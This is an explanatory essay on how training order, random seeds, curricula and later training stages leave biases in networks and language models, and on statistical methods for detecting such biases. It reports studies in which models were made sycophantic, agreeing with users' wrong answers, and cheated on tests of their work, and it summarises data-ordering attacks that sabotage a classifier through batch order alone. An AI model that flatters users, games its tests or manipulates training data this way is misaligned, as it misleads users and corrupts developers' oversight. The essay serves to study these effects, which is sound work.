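### What ordinary shuffling does to small groups

In theory, the order of examples could have a tiny or large effect, so researchers have to measure it under ordinary random shuffling. In the most direct study, *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023), Ganesh, Chang and colleagues trained small networks, with one hidden layer of 64 units, on three tasks. Two used US census records to predict whether a person has a high income and whether a person has a job. The third was to decide whether someone in a photo is smiling.

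Each network received a score, called average odds, for how differently it treats women and men. Suppose the income model recognises 70% of the high-earning women and 80% of the high-earning men, and wrongly labels 5% of the other women and 9% of the other men as high earners. The gaps are 10 and 4 points, so the score is their average, 7. A score of zero would mean equal error rates for women and men.

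Ganesh and colleagues ran each condition 50 times. In one condition, the runs had different starting parameters but the same data order. This order changed from epoch to epoch, but any given epoch had the same order in every run. In another condition, the runs had the same starting parameters but different data orders. The researchers computed how strongly the fairness scores of different runs rose and fell together from epoch 100 to epoch 300.

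| Task | Same data order, different start | Same start, different data order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Employment | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Smiling | 0.92 | 0.01 |

These figures are average correlations between pairs of runs. Networks that saw the examples in the same order had almost the same fairness score at any given epoch, even with different random starting parameters. When networks shared starting parameters but not the order, their scores were almost unrelated. The result held for two other fairness measures, a larger network, a smaller batch and a higher learning rate. It weakened somewhat with dropout, which switches off random units at each training step. At a dropout rate of 30%, the correlations for income were 0.80 with a shared order and 0.13 with shared starting parameters.

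Overall performance varied much less than fairness did, because the unstable predictions are concentrated in small groups. In the income data, high-earning women are the smallest of the four groups formed by gender and income. Between epochs 100 and 300, long after overall accuracy had levelled off, the share of people whose predicted class changed at least once was almost twice as high among high-earning women as in any other group. Two separate measures of the networks' uncertainty were also highest for high-earning women.

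Simple arithmetic makes it plausible that the order of examples affects small groups more than large ones. In a random batch of 128 people, a group that makes up 5% of the data has 6.4 members on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.5, so its share of the gradient routinely varies by almost 40%. A group that makes up half the data has 64 members on average, with a standard deviation of 5.7, so its share varies by only 9%. The small group also has fewer examples to hold the decision boundary in place, so the same change in the parameters tends to flip more of its predictions. Ten changed answers can then move the error rate by ten points in a group of 100 people, compared with one point in a group of 1,000.

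To test how quickly batch order affects fairness, Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 checkpoints from different runs and epochs and trained them all further on the same sequence of batches. Their fairness scores grew closer as they trained on more of the shared batches. A sequence from the end of an epoch that had produced an unusually fair network made the others fair too, and one from an unusually unfair epoch made them all unfair. Differences shrink in the same way in the one-parameter example, where each pass through the two batches in a shared order multiplies any earlier difference by 0.54, leaving less than 5% of it after five passes.

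In one experiment, researchers took 50 trained networks and gave each one more epoch on the full income data, in an order they chose. They fixed the ratio of high-earning to other women in the last part of the epoch and put the leftover examples at the front. This one epoch shifted accuracy from one group to another while overall accuracy changed little, except at extreme ratios. With equal numbers of high-earning and other women at the end, the networks were about as fair as those produced by established bias-reduction methods. With one high-earning woman to three others, they were less fair than networks given ordinary training. Both orders used the same dataset, so an audit of its composition would have found no difference between the two cases.

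These networks are tiny and were trained on the same data hundreds of times. Most language models are trained with a falling learning rate, which should give the last batches much less influence. The starting parameters can also matter more than the order. In the subliminal-learning experiments, a preference passed between models far more often when they shared starting parameters than when they shared only the data order.

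The finding is compatible with the ImageNet experiments, in which networks trained with different random orders classified mostly the same photos correctly. Networks can agree on the great majority of inputs and differ on a small number of uncertain ones. If many of those uncertain inputs come from one group, the error rate for that group will vary considerably from network to network.

### Language models trained more than once

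Few people can afford to train a large language model repeatedly to see how the results vary. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest set of such runs, with ten at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, all trained on the same 300-billion-token collection. Each run has its own random seed, the number that determines all the random choices. The seed changes both the starting parameters and the data order, so these runs show the total effect of chance but not how much of it comes from order.

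Average accuracy was steady. Of the 50 runs, only two stood out, both at the largest size, and both had sudden jumps in their loss during training. Individual answers were much less steady. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa was around 0.5 from about step 10,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. If the questions have four options and the models use each option equally often, $p_e$ is 0.25 and $p_o$ is about 0.625. Two runs of the same model with nearly the same score would then give different answers to more than a third of the questions.

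Kappa had been higher earlier, about 0.7 near step 1,000. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the runs had picked up the same wrong default answers by then and diverged as they learned more.

In van der Wal and colleagues' tests of gender bias, models of all sizes shifted suddenly towards male words between about step 100 and step 1,000, around the time they learned grammatical gender. That timing suggests a cause in the text that all the runs shared. But the bias scores varied widely between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable tests, with too few or poorly written items, rather than to real differences in bias. They may be right, but a small test can also hide a real difference, and the data aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

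Fine-tuning shows a similar pattern. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned language models on the same instruction data with three random seeds and tested them for cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists study in people. Some biases were consistent across seeds, while others were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varied somewhat less. Averaging the bias scores over the seeds gave a stable pattern that correlated strongly with the biases of the fully fine-tuned model. So a given dataset and base model typically produce certain biases, but a single fine-tuning run can be a poor guide to them.

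There is less evidence for larger models, and it consists mostly of averages. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three runs of a model with 3 billion parameters, each with its own starting parameters and data order. Their average scores across a set of tests were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. The paper links this stability to the large training batches, which make each gradient less noisy. Small groups would also vary less in large batches: a batch of 12,800 people would contain 640 from the 5% group, give or take 25, or about 4%. But the PolyPythias runs also had steady averages, and their individual answers still differed, so three similar averages don't show how much the 3-billion-parameter runs would differ on a particular topic or group.

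### A user meets only one run

Developers shuffle so that no order is favoured, and across many runs the accidents of order roughly cancel. A person who uses the model doesn't get the average of many runs. For some kind of input $K$, the bias of run $r$ has two parts:

$$\text{bias}_r(K) = b(K) + d_r(K)$$

The first part, $b(K)$, is the average over all the runs that the developer might have made with this data and method. The second, $d_r(K)$, is the difference between run $r$ and that average. It is random before training but constant once the developer releases the model, because the model's parameters are then fixed.

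Suppose a bank's loan model tends to wrongly reject reliable women more often than reliable men. Across many possible training runs, the gap between the two wrongful rejection rates averages 4 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 3 points and a roughly bell-shaped spread. About one run in six will then have a gap above 7 points, and about one in eleven will have a gap against men. The bank uses the model from a single run. If that model has a gap of 8 points, a statistician comparing runs would call half of the gap noise, because it comes from chance in training. For the applicants, all 8 points are systematic bias, because the same parameters process every application, including resubmitted ones.

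A fairness test of the released model measures both parts together, which is what its users need. A test of another run, such as the one in the paper that introduced the method, doesn't measure $d_r(K)$ for the model they use. Users who have learned to correct for a model's biases also can't assume that the next version has the same ones, even if the developer changed only the seed, and a bias that disappears after retraining may return in a later version.

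Developers can reduce the accidental part, $d_r(K)$, by averaging the outputs of several runs, though this does not change $b(K)$. The model averaging behind OLMo 2 is a related method. Developers can also estimate the typical size of the accidental part, sometimes from a single run. Ganesh and colleagues found that fairness varied about as much between the epochs of a single run as between the final networks of 200 runs. The two cumulative distributions differed by at most 0.07, and the difference was not statistically significant. For networks like theirs, measuring 50 checkpoints from one run can replace training 50 networks and takes much less compute. This probably works less well for a language model that sees its data once with a falling learning rate, because its early checkpoints are much weaker than its late ones.

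### Orders that aren't random

Random shuffling limits the effect of order because the pairwise terms point in different directions from one epoch to the next and partly cancel. If every epoch repeats the same order, the terms can add up. Over 400 epochs, equal-sized terms that all point in one direction add up to 400 times the size of a single term. If they point in random directions, the total is typically only about 20 times that size, the square root of 400.

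*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) describes an experiment in which the order of examples seems to have made a very large difference. The task was modular addition, in this case adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 9,973, much as a clock keeps the remainder after 12. Four small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, started with the same parameters and trained on the same 300,000 pairs of numbers, about 0.3% of all possible pairs. Only the order of the pairs differed.

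| Order of the training pairs | Test accuracy | Epochs of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorted by the first number's remainder after division by 99, same every epoch | 99.5% | 487 |
| One random shuffle, same every epoch | 99.5% | 659 |
| A new random shuffle every epoch | 0.30% | 5,000 |
| Sorted by the correct answer, same every epoch | 0.01% | 5,000 |

Training stopped when a network reached 99.5%. The network trained on pairs reshuffled every epoch memorised them all but hardly learned to add pairs it had not trained on. The network trained on pairs sorted by answer never did better than guessing, presumably because each batch contained only eight or nine neighbouring answers and the next batch had different ones.

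The successful networks learned to represent the numbers as combinations of waves. When the pairs were sorted by their remainders after division by 99, the first wave to emerge made 101 cycles over the 9,973 numbers, and 9,973 divided by 99 is about 101. LeDoux repeated the training with six seeds, each with its own selection of pairs, and the same wave dominated every time, though one network never got beyond about 25% accuracy. The spacing of 99 existed only in the order of the pairs, so someone who read all 300,000 in a different order could not have told where the 101 came from.

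This is a preprint by a single independent researcher on one artificial task, and the task suits the effect unusually well. LeDoux's explanation is that almost any fixed order of numbers on a "clock" contains some regular wave that helps with addition on that clock. Sentences and photographs don't obviously have this property. The comparison network, which got a new shuffle every epoch, also ran with only one seed. The advantage was modest when there was plenty of data. In a smaller version that used remainders after division by 97 and trained on about a quarter of all pairs, the network learned the task with every order except sorting by answer, and a fixed random shuffle took between 9% and 32% fewer epochs than a new shuffle each time.

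It is also unclear whether the benefit comes from the order of the batches or from their constant contents. A fixed order keeps the same 256 pairs together in a batch in every epoch, whereas a new shuffle regroups them. LeDoux treats the two effects as one and leaves separating them to later research.

In the preprint, LeDoux claims that order accounts for about 85% of the gradient in an epoch, even under ordinary shuffling. LeDoux compared the average gradient of an actual epoch with the average over three reshuffled epochs from the same checkpoint. The part that pointed in the same direction counted as "content", and the rest counted as "ordering". LeDoux acknowledges that the "ordering" part includes the random noise any one shuffle produces. That part was 87% for the network whose data was reshuffled every epoch, which learned almost nothing general, and 83% and 84% for the two networks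 that succeeded, so the figure doesn't measure how much a model learns from order. The analysis is also inconsistent. The method makes the two parts perpendicular, so their cosine similarity should be zero, but the preprint reports about 0.4.

Experiments that deliberately ordered the data to do harm give stronger evidence that order alone can matter on natural data. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes. It normally reached 90.5% accuracy on new photos. When they changed only the order of whole batches, that accuracy fell to between 78% and 80%, although accuracy on the training photos stayed above 99%. When they also moved photos between batches, the classifier did little better than guessing for nearly all of the training. A random shuffle would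 almost never produce orders this harmful. The effect also depends on the task and the model, since a classifier of news texts barely changed when whole batches were reordered.

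## What early and late training data leave behind

Developers shuffle within a dataset, but they often train on whole datasets one after another, as in the stages of SmolLM2's training. The pairwise order effects then all favour the same dataset, rather than partly cancelling as they do when the data is shuffled together, so order can matter much more than it does between two shuffles.

Data seen late in training may have a disproportionate influence on the finished model because later updates overwrite earlier ones. This is a recency effect. There can also be a primacy effect, in which early data has a lasting influence on what the model can learn afterwards. Both can happen in the same model, which may lose the details of its early texts but keep the internal features it developed to predict them.

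### How later updates overwrite earlier ones

Suppose a model with one parameter trains on dataset A until it reaches A's lowest point, $a$. It then takes $n$ steps on dataset B, whose lowest point is $b$ and whose curvature is $h$. With learning rate $\eta$, the parameter ends at

$$\theta_n = b + (a-b)(1-\eta h)^n$$

If $\eta h = 0.01$, 37% of the parameter's initial distance to $b$ remains after 100 steps and 0.7% after 500, by which point A has almost no effect. But if the developer cuts the learning rate to a hundredth just before B starts, 95% of the distance remains after the same 500 steps. The data and their order are identical in both cases, so the difference in which dataset dominates is due entirely to the learning rate schedule.

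For small steps, the surviving share depends only on the sum of the learning rates after the switch. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern in *Octen-WebGR* for a much larger system, a language model that memorises which web page people want for a given search. How much the model forgot of a search and its page depended on the sum of the learning rates over the steps since it was last trained on them, whatever the batch size. This is a company report on private data, with one run per configuration.

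If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, a quarter of the learning rate summed over all of training remains after the halfway point, and a sixteenth after the three-quarter point. Later data are therefore less likely to be overwritten, but they also change the model less. Xu and colleagues recommend showing important examples late, but while the learning rate is still at least about a quarter of its peak. On this schedule, that means no later than about three-quarters of the way through.

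### Why the best-retained data need not come last

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, introduced a direct way to see which part of training a model has retained best. They take the finished model and compute its loss on its own training batches, in the order in which it saw them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{re}}(t) = \mathcal{L}(B_t;\theta_T)$$

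Here $B_t$ is the batch from step $t$ and $\theta_T$ are the final parameters. The batches come from a shuffled dataset, so early ones are no harder than late ones on average, and a model that retained them all equally would produce a flat curve. In the measured curves, the final model's loss on forgotten early batches is about as high as on unseen text. The loss then dips for later batches and often rises again before the end.

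Most large language models train with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step (weight decay). The curve's shape follows mostly from this. An update enters the parameters in proportion to the learning rate at that moment, and every later step shrinks what is left of it. With weight decay $\lambda$, the share of update $i$ in the final parameters is

$$c_i = \eta_i\lambda \prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda)$$

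For a learning rate that falls linearly from $\eta_{\max}$ to zero, and leaving out the warm-up, this is proportional to

$$(1-t)\,e^{-(1-t)^2/2\tau}, \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{\eta_{\max}\lambda T}$$

where $t$ now runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. The factor $1-t$ is the falling learning rate, which favours early data, and the exponential is the shrinking, which favours late data. Their product is largest at $t = 1-\sqrt{\tau}$ (if $\tau$ is below 1). With $\tau = 0.1$, the updates that count most come 68% of the way through.

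The real optimum is later than this, because an update is computed for the network as it was at the time and becomes less useful as the rest of the network changes. Bergsma and colleagues account for this by multiplying a power of $c$ by a power of $t$, and fit both exponents to measured curves. With exponents of 1 and 2, chosen only for illustration, the peak in the example moves from 68% to 79%.

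They also tested whether the curve shows where to put valuable data. They trained models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens each, including 5 billion tokens of code-rich text. Each of ten models got that text in a different tenth of training. Under a schedule that cut the learning rate to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps, the model that did best on new code had received the code-rich text just before the cut, where the curve was lowest. The ordinary training loss fell quickly after the cut, which would have suggested putting the code-rich text there instead.

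So saving the best data for last is risky when the last steps are tiny. Bergsma and colleagues think these tiny steps explain why a final training stage that included the training set of a school maths test didn't improve the largest Llama 3 model's score on that test. When they later continued pretraining a model with 3.9 billion parameters, good data worked better in the middle of the continued pretraining than at the end, at all three peak learning rates they tried.

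A dataset's share of the tokens is therefore an unreliable measure of how much systematic bias it introduces. A slanted source that makes up 2% of the text may leave little behind if it comes at the start, and considerably more if it falls in the dip of the curve. But the curve only measures how well the model remembers particular texts. A model may do no better on its early batches than on unseen text, even though those batches shaped the features it used to learn everything else.

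### How early data can get in the way

The one-parameter model above has no primacy effect, since enough steps on B always bring it to $b$. A real network can become harder to change. For example, the output of one unit might be $\tanh(w)$, a curve that is steep around zero and flattens towards −1 and +1. Its slope is 1 at $w = 0$. If early data push $w$ up to 3, the slope falls to about 0.01, and later data that require a different output from this unit produce a gradient about a hundred times smaller. Many modern networks use units that output zero below a threshold, and such a unit gets no gradient while its input stays below the threshold. Researchers use the term "loss of plasticity" for the general decline in a network's ability to adapt.

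Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, measured primacy by training pairs of networks that differ only in their first phase. One network starts on the target data and the other on something else, and then both go through the same second phase, which consists mostly of target data. The measure is the gap in target loss that remains at the end:

$$\Delta = \ell(\theta_{\text{other first}}) - \ell(\theta_{\text{target first}})$$

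The first experiments used small image classifiers. For the first 30,000 updates, some networks learned a real task, such as recognising handwritten digits, while others memorised random labels. Over the next 120,000 updates, three in four updates used the real task and one in four used newly made random labels. Small networks that had started with random labels ended up clearly worse at the real task than those that had started with it. This gap shrank to almost nothing as the networks got wider.

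The small networks were large enough to learn the real task, because networks of the same size learned it well when it came first. They also did poorly on the random labels they had memorised at the start, so the harm from memorising those labels lasted longer than the memory of them. Harwani and Zheng compared the units most active for the random labels with those most active later for the real task. These were often the same units in small networks, but mostly different ones in wide networks. This fits the idea that early data occupy units that later data have to share, though it is only a correlation across network sizes.

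Harwani and Zheng then ran a similar experiment on language models of 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. For the first half of training, each model read either English or one of four other kinds of text: code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, every model read the same mixture, with three batches of English to one of the other text. At every size and with every other kind of text, the models that started on the other text ended with a higher English loss than those that started on English. They plot the gaps as percentages of the English-first loss but describe them in the text only as substantial.

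Their remedy, Exposure Therapy, gives the model a little of the later data from the beginning. Each step has a 30% chance of replacing the scheduled batch with one from a fixed tenth of the English data. This reduced the English loss in every combination they tested. It also improved the average loss over English and the other text.

### Order or amount?

The language-model comparison has a serious problem, which is that the English-first models also read far more English. The shares follow from the design.

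| Training | English in first half | English in second half | English overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English first | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Other text first | 0% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Other text first, with Exposure Therapy | 30% | 82.5% | 56.25% |

The English-first models saw 2.3 times as much English as the others, so they should predict English better even if order had no effect. Exposure Therapy raises the amount of English by half, so its benefit for English isn't surprising either. The amounts alone could also explain the average loss, which Harwani and Zheng compute on equal parts of English and the other text. On that test, the English-first models generally did worst, those that started on other text did better, and those with Exposure Therapy did best. Their training mixtures get closer to 50:50 in the same order.

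More steps on English would matter less if the models had already learned all they could from it. Harwani and Zheng consider each phase largely long enough for that. But their largest model was trained on about 1.4 billion bytes in total, or 1.4 bytes per parameter, whereas the smaller Olmo 3 model was trained on around 850 tokens per parameter. A model trained on so little text would normally still improve with more. Too little training was also mostly responsible for what looked like a lack of capacity in the web-page model of Xu and colleagues. A version with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on each search and its page 16 times, ranked the right page first for 67.4% of searches, compared with 64.3% for a version with 14 billion parameters trained on each pair only twice.

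The amount of data doesn't explain everything, however. In one variation, Harwani and Zheng reversed the order, so that English came first and the second half contained only the other text. Exposure Therapy then raised the share of that text from 50% to 65%. The loss fell for German and Finnish but hardly changed for code and mathematics. Extra data in the first half apparently did little for code and mathematics once the model had an uninterrupted half to learn them, which looks more like recency than primacy.

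The image experiments separate the effects of order and amount better. The target-first networks got only a third more updates on the real task than the others (120,000 against 90,000), and the extra updates mostly repeated images the networks had already seen, after performance had levelled off. The experiments are fairly good evidence that primacy exists in small networks, at least when the early data are meaningless. The language-model results are compatible with primacy but don't establish how much of the gap it causes. A simple control would train the models that started on other text for two-thirds longer on the same mixture, so that they got as much English as the English-first models. Any remaining gap would be much harder to attribute to the amount of English.

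### Easy texts before hard ones

The evidence is mixed on whether language models benefit from starting with easy material, as schools do. The approach seems sensible if early data shape what a model can learn later. Elgaar and Amiri trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens, with the same texts in four orders. One order was random, and the other three sorted the texts by the age at which people typically learn the words, by how common the words are, or by how varied the verbs are. Sorting the texts also changed when each kind of source appeared.

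Sorting had few effects on grammar tests, and they went in both directions. Sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one type of question construction by about nine percentage points on average, with the largest gains in the smallest models and none at 410 million parameters. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" and "at least" by about 14 points. Sorting by age of learning made no consistent difference. When Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb-variety order, much of its advantage disappeared, so the direction of the sort seems to matter.

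These averages come from few independent runs. Elgaar and Amiri repeated the training with different seeds only for the two smallest model sizes, and PolyPythias showed how much individual answers vary between seeds. The random order also did worse late in training for a reason that may not apply to large models. In small models trained for this long, a few directions came to dominate the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into word probabilities, and the loss rose again. Sorted orders avoided this. The difference had mostly disappeared at 410 million parameters, and a comparison at 1 billion parameters gave no reason to expect it to return.

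Sorting also interacts with the learning rate. If the rate falls linearly to zero, the first quarter of the texts gets seven-sixteenths of the summed learning rate and the last quarter gets one-sixteenth. An easy-to-hard order therefore gives easy texts more weight than hard ones, even though each text appears once. If two orders are compared under only this schedule, researchers can't separate the effect of the sequence from the effect of the reweighting. For bias, the uneven results on grammar are probably the more useful finding, because they show that an order can look harmless on average and still weaken one skill.

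### Pretraining's hold on reinforcement learning

Pretraining is the longest early phase for most language models. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked whether pretraining limits what models learn from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each attempt and rewards the correct ones.

The first experiment was a small version with images of digits, which allowed control over the pretraining data. The frequency of the $i$-th most common digit was proportional to $i^{-\beta}$. With $\beta = 1.2$, the most common of ten digits makes up about 40% of the images and the rarest about 2.6%. After pretraining, the network was trained with a reward for each correct answer. The more skewed the pretraining data had been, the longer the network took to master the rare digits, even when the reward phase consisted mainly of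 them. Long training on rare digits made it forget the common ones.

They split maths problems by how often a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, could already solve them, and trained separate copies of the model on the easy and the hard ones. They then counted the test problems that each copy solved at least once in 128 attempts. This measure picks up very weak abilities, since a model that succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a problem has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128.

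| Reinforcement learning on | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All problems | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy problems | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard problems | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on all the problems reduced the range of problems the model could solve. Training only on hard ones roughly preserved that range, and the gains were too small to support a conclusion (0.2 points is one problem in 500). After four times as many steps on hard problems, the model solved more of the ones it previously could not solve at all, but it stopped solving so many easy ones that its total fell.

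Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to primacy, meaning that the model keeps relying on features from pretraining and improves mainly where those features already suit the problem. As evidence, they show that a straight-line extrapolation from the starting parameters predicts the behavior of several models trained with reinforcement learning almost exactly. The extrapolation is less accurate for the models they checked that were trained on example answers.

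Part of the result has a simpler explanation, which is that a model can only learn from a reward it sometimes gets. If it solves a problem in 1% of its attempts and makes eight attempts, it succeeds at least once only about 8% of the time. The rest of the time, there is nothing to reinforce. Similarly, a network with skewed pretraining seldom guesses the rare digits, so it is seldom rewarded for them. Under either explanation, reinforcement learning tends to improve what the model already does fairly well, which gives little reason to expect the last stage of training to repair a weakness from the first.

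### A trace of the order inside the model

Training order can leave a trace in a model's internal state even when it has no visible effect on the model's answers. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets in a row. The datasets contained the same kinds of questions about famous people, 16,000 in all, with every name replaced by a made-up one so that the model couldn't use what it had learned in pretraining. The names differed systematically only in when the model learned about them.

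The researchers then asked the model about each name and recorded its activations, the numbers that its units compute. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to tell names in the first dataset from names in the sixth. The probe was right about 90% of the time on names left out of its training. The average activations for the six datasets lay nearly on a line, in the order in which the model was trained on them.

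The trace mostly reflects recency. When the researchers trained the model on an old dataset again, that dataset moved to the "most recent" end of the line. Longer training on a dataset also moved it in that direction. But recency can't be the whole explanation, because the trace remained after the researchers trained the model for 30 more epochs on all six datasets mixed together, which gave every name the same recent history. A probe retrained on the new activations still distinguished the first dataset from the sixth about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained only on mixed data from the beginning showed no such difference.

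So gradient descent doesn't necessarily remove a trace of training order once the data no longer comes in that order. The loss neither rewards nor penalises keeping it. The trace may have survived partly because the researchers kept the learning rate constant and switched off weight decay, which would have gradually removed whatever the later data didn't maintain.

The experiment doesn't show that the trace changes what the model says. The probe is right about only 63% of the names, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't claim that the model uses this information when it answers ordinary questions. After extra fine-tuning, a model trained in two stages could report with 80% accuracy which stage an unfamiliar name came from, so it can at least access the information. A weaker signal, about which stage had contained a particular training question, disappeared after mixed training. To link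 the trace to bias, someone would have to alter it inside the model and find that the answers change, for example that the model relies more on recently learned claims than on old ones.

### Later training that strengthens an early bias

A recency effect cannot be relied on to remove earlier biases, because later training sometimes strengthens them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) describes a case where this happened often. Africa and Mani first fine-tuned language models on conversations in which users proposed correct answers to maths problems and the model confirmed them. The models learned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people whether or not they are right. For example, they would confirm that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6.

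The models then went through a second stage, consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar answers across different samples or wordings. Developers like such methods because the model's own outputs serve as targets, so few or no human labels are needed. Africa and Mani tried seven of these methods, and only 25% of 174 runs reduced sycophancy. In Llama models without prior instruction tuning, the second stage raised sycophancy by 19.8 percentage points on average.

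One of the seven methods keeps an answer only if the model gives the same answer in another format, which could strengthen a bias. Suppose a model gives a sycophantic answer, confirming something wrong, with probability 0.7, independently in each format. Both answers are then sycophantic 49% of the time and neither is 9% of the time, so 84% of the pairs that agree are sycophantic. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 sharpens the distribution by the same amount, but here the sharpened answers become the data for the next round of training. If the probability is 0.3 instead, the share is 16%, and the same procedure reduces the bias. Keeping only answers that agree therefore reinforces whatever the model already does most of the time. In a control experiment, Africa and Mani trained models on a single answer per question, with no selection or scoring, and sycophancy stayed about the same, which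 supports a role for this kind of selection.

Other biases responded differently. Some models had learned a spurious correlation between certain words in restaurant reviews, such as "ambiance", and the rating. The later stage reduced this bias in half of the runs but left it unchanged overall. Models that had learned to cheat on tests of their work usually cheated less afterwards. Africa and Mani suggest that cheating takes many forms and weakens under a method that requires consistency, while sycophantic answers nearly all follow the same template.

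The researchers planted these biases deliberately, and naturally occurring ones may be weaker or less uniform. Llama models that were already instruction-tuned showed almost no change in sycophancy on average (−0.2 points). The effect of a later stage therefore depends on what the earlier stages left in the model, and a developer who adds the same stage to two models may reduce a bias in one and strengthen it in the other.

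## How biases are detected

The same data can leave different biases in different models, so the surest way to learn how a particular model behaves is to test it on far more inputs than any user would try. Some tests require only the model's answers, but others require its training data or internal activations, which usually only the developer has.

### Accuracy by subgroup

The simplest test is to divide labelled examples into subgroups and compute the error rate in each. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained the small language model BERT to recognise abusive online comments. They tested it on 16 subgroups, formed by whether a comment was abusive and which of eight identities it mentioned. Average accuracy was 92.6%, but accuracy on the worst subgroup, abusive comments that mentioned Christians, was 59.0%.

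Such a test covers only subgroups that somebody has labelled. With the misread hospital scans, the fault would show up only if the hospital had recorded which machine took each scan. Small subgroups also give noisy results. In another of Ravuru and Srivastava's tests, the hardest of six subgroups had 87 examples, so its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

The worst subgroup also tends to look worse than it is, because testers pick it after seeing the results. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in each of 16 subgroups, and the tester has 100 examples of each. The lowest measured accuracy will be around 73% by chance. A tester can avoid this by finding the worst subgroup with half of the examples and measuring it with the other half.

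### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model accepts two groups of applicants at different rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$. A test at the 5% level reports a difference in 5% of cases where none exists. Its power is the probability that it detects a difference that does exist. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of cases needed in each group is about

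$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 60% and 50%, the square brackets contain 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49, and the squared gap is 0.01. The result is 7.85 × 49, or about 385 cases per group.

The number of test cases needed to detect a gap between two groups is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many cases. If one group is rare and the tester draws cases at random, even more are needed, because most of the cases come from the other group.

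| Acceptance rates | Cases per group, equal groups | Total if the second group is 5% of cases | Total if it is 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% and 50% | 385 | 4,100 | 19,800 |
| 60% and 55% | 1,531 | 16,300 | 78,500 |
| 60% and 58% | 9,490 | 100,600 | 482,800 |
| 60% and 59% | 37,824 | 399,600 | 1.9 million |

The last two columns don't apply if a tester deliberately collects more cases from the rare group, provided enough exist. Asking the model about the same application 385 times doesn't help, because the formula assumes separate cases.

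A small audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of fairness. With 385 cases per group and a real gap of 2 points, the test would detect the gap only about 9% of the time. A tester who makes 16 comparisons and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm has to use a stricter significance level for each one, which raises the number of cases needed per group from 385 to about 700.

### Paired inputs

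A tester can manage with far fewer cases by changing one feature of an input, such as the applicant's first name, and giving the model both versions. Differences between applicants then no longer blur the comparison. Only the pairs on which the decision changes carry information. If $b$ pairs flip in favour of one version and $c$ in favour of the other, McNemar's test computes

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

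and reports a difference at the 5% level if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Take acceptance rates of 60% and 50% again, and suppose that 12% of the pairs flip one way and 2% the other. About 108 pairs are then enough, or 216 answers instead of 770. If the model decided each version independently, half of the pairs would flip and the saving would disappear.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used paired inputs to test seven language models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. The tests used 766 to 2,500 inputs per feature, and most of the gaps found in hiring were 3 to 5 percentage points. In five of the seven models, changing only names and pronouns revealed a preference for women.

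One loan test changed only a single sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it rarely gave religion as a reason. The reported p-value implies that the edit changed roughly 350 of the 2,500 decisions, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. A single changed decision proves very little, because the same edit moved many others the opposite way. Some decisions might have changed even if the model had read the same application twice.

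The method depends on the edit changing only one thing, which is hard to ensure. A first name, for example, can also suggest age, class or nationality. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model check the edits, and this check removed 42% of the features they planned to test. They also warn that the direction of a bias may partly reflect the rest of the application, such as when a female name appears beside a stereotypically male career.

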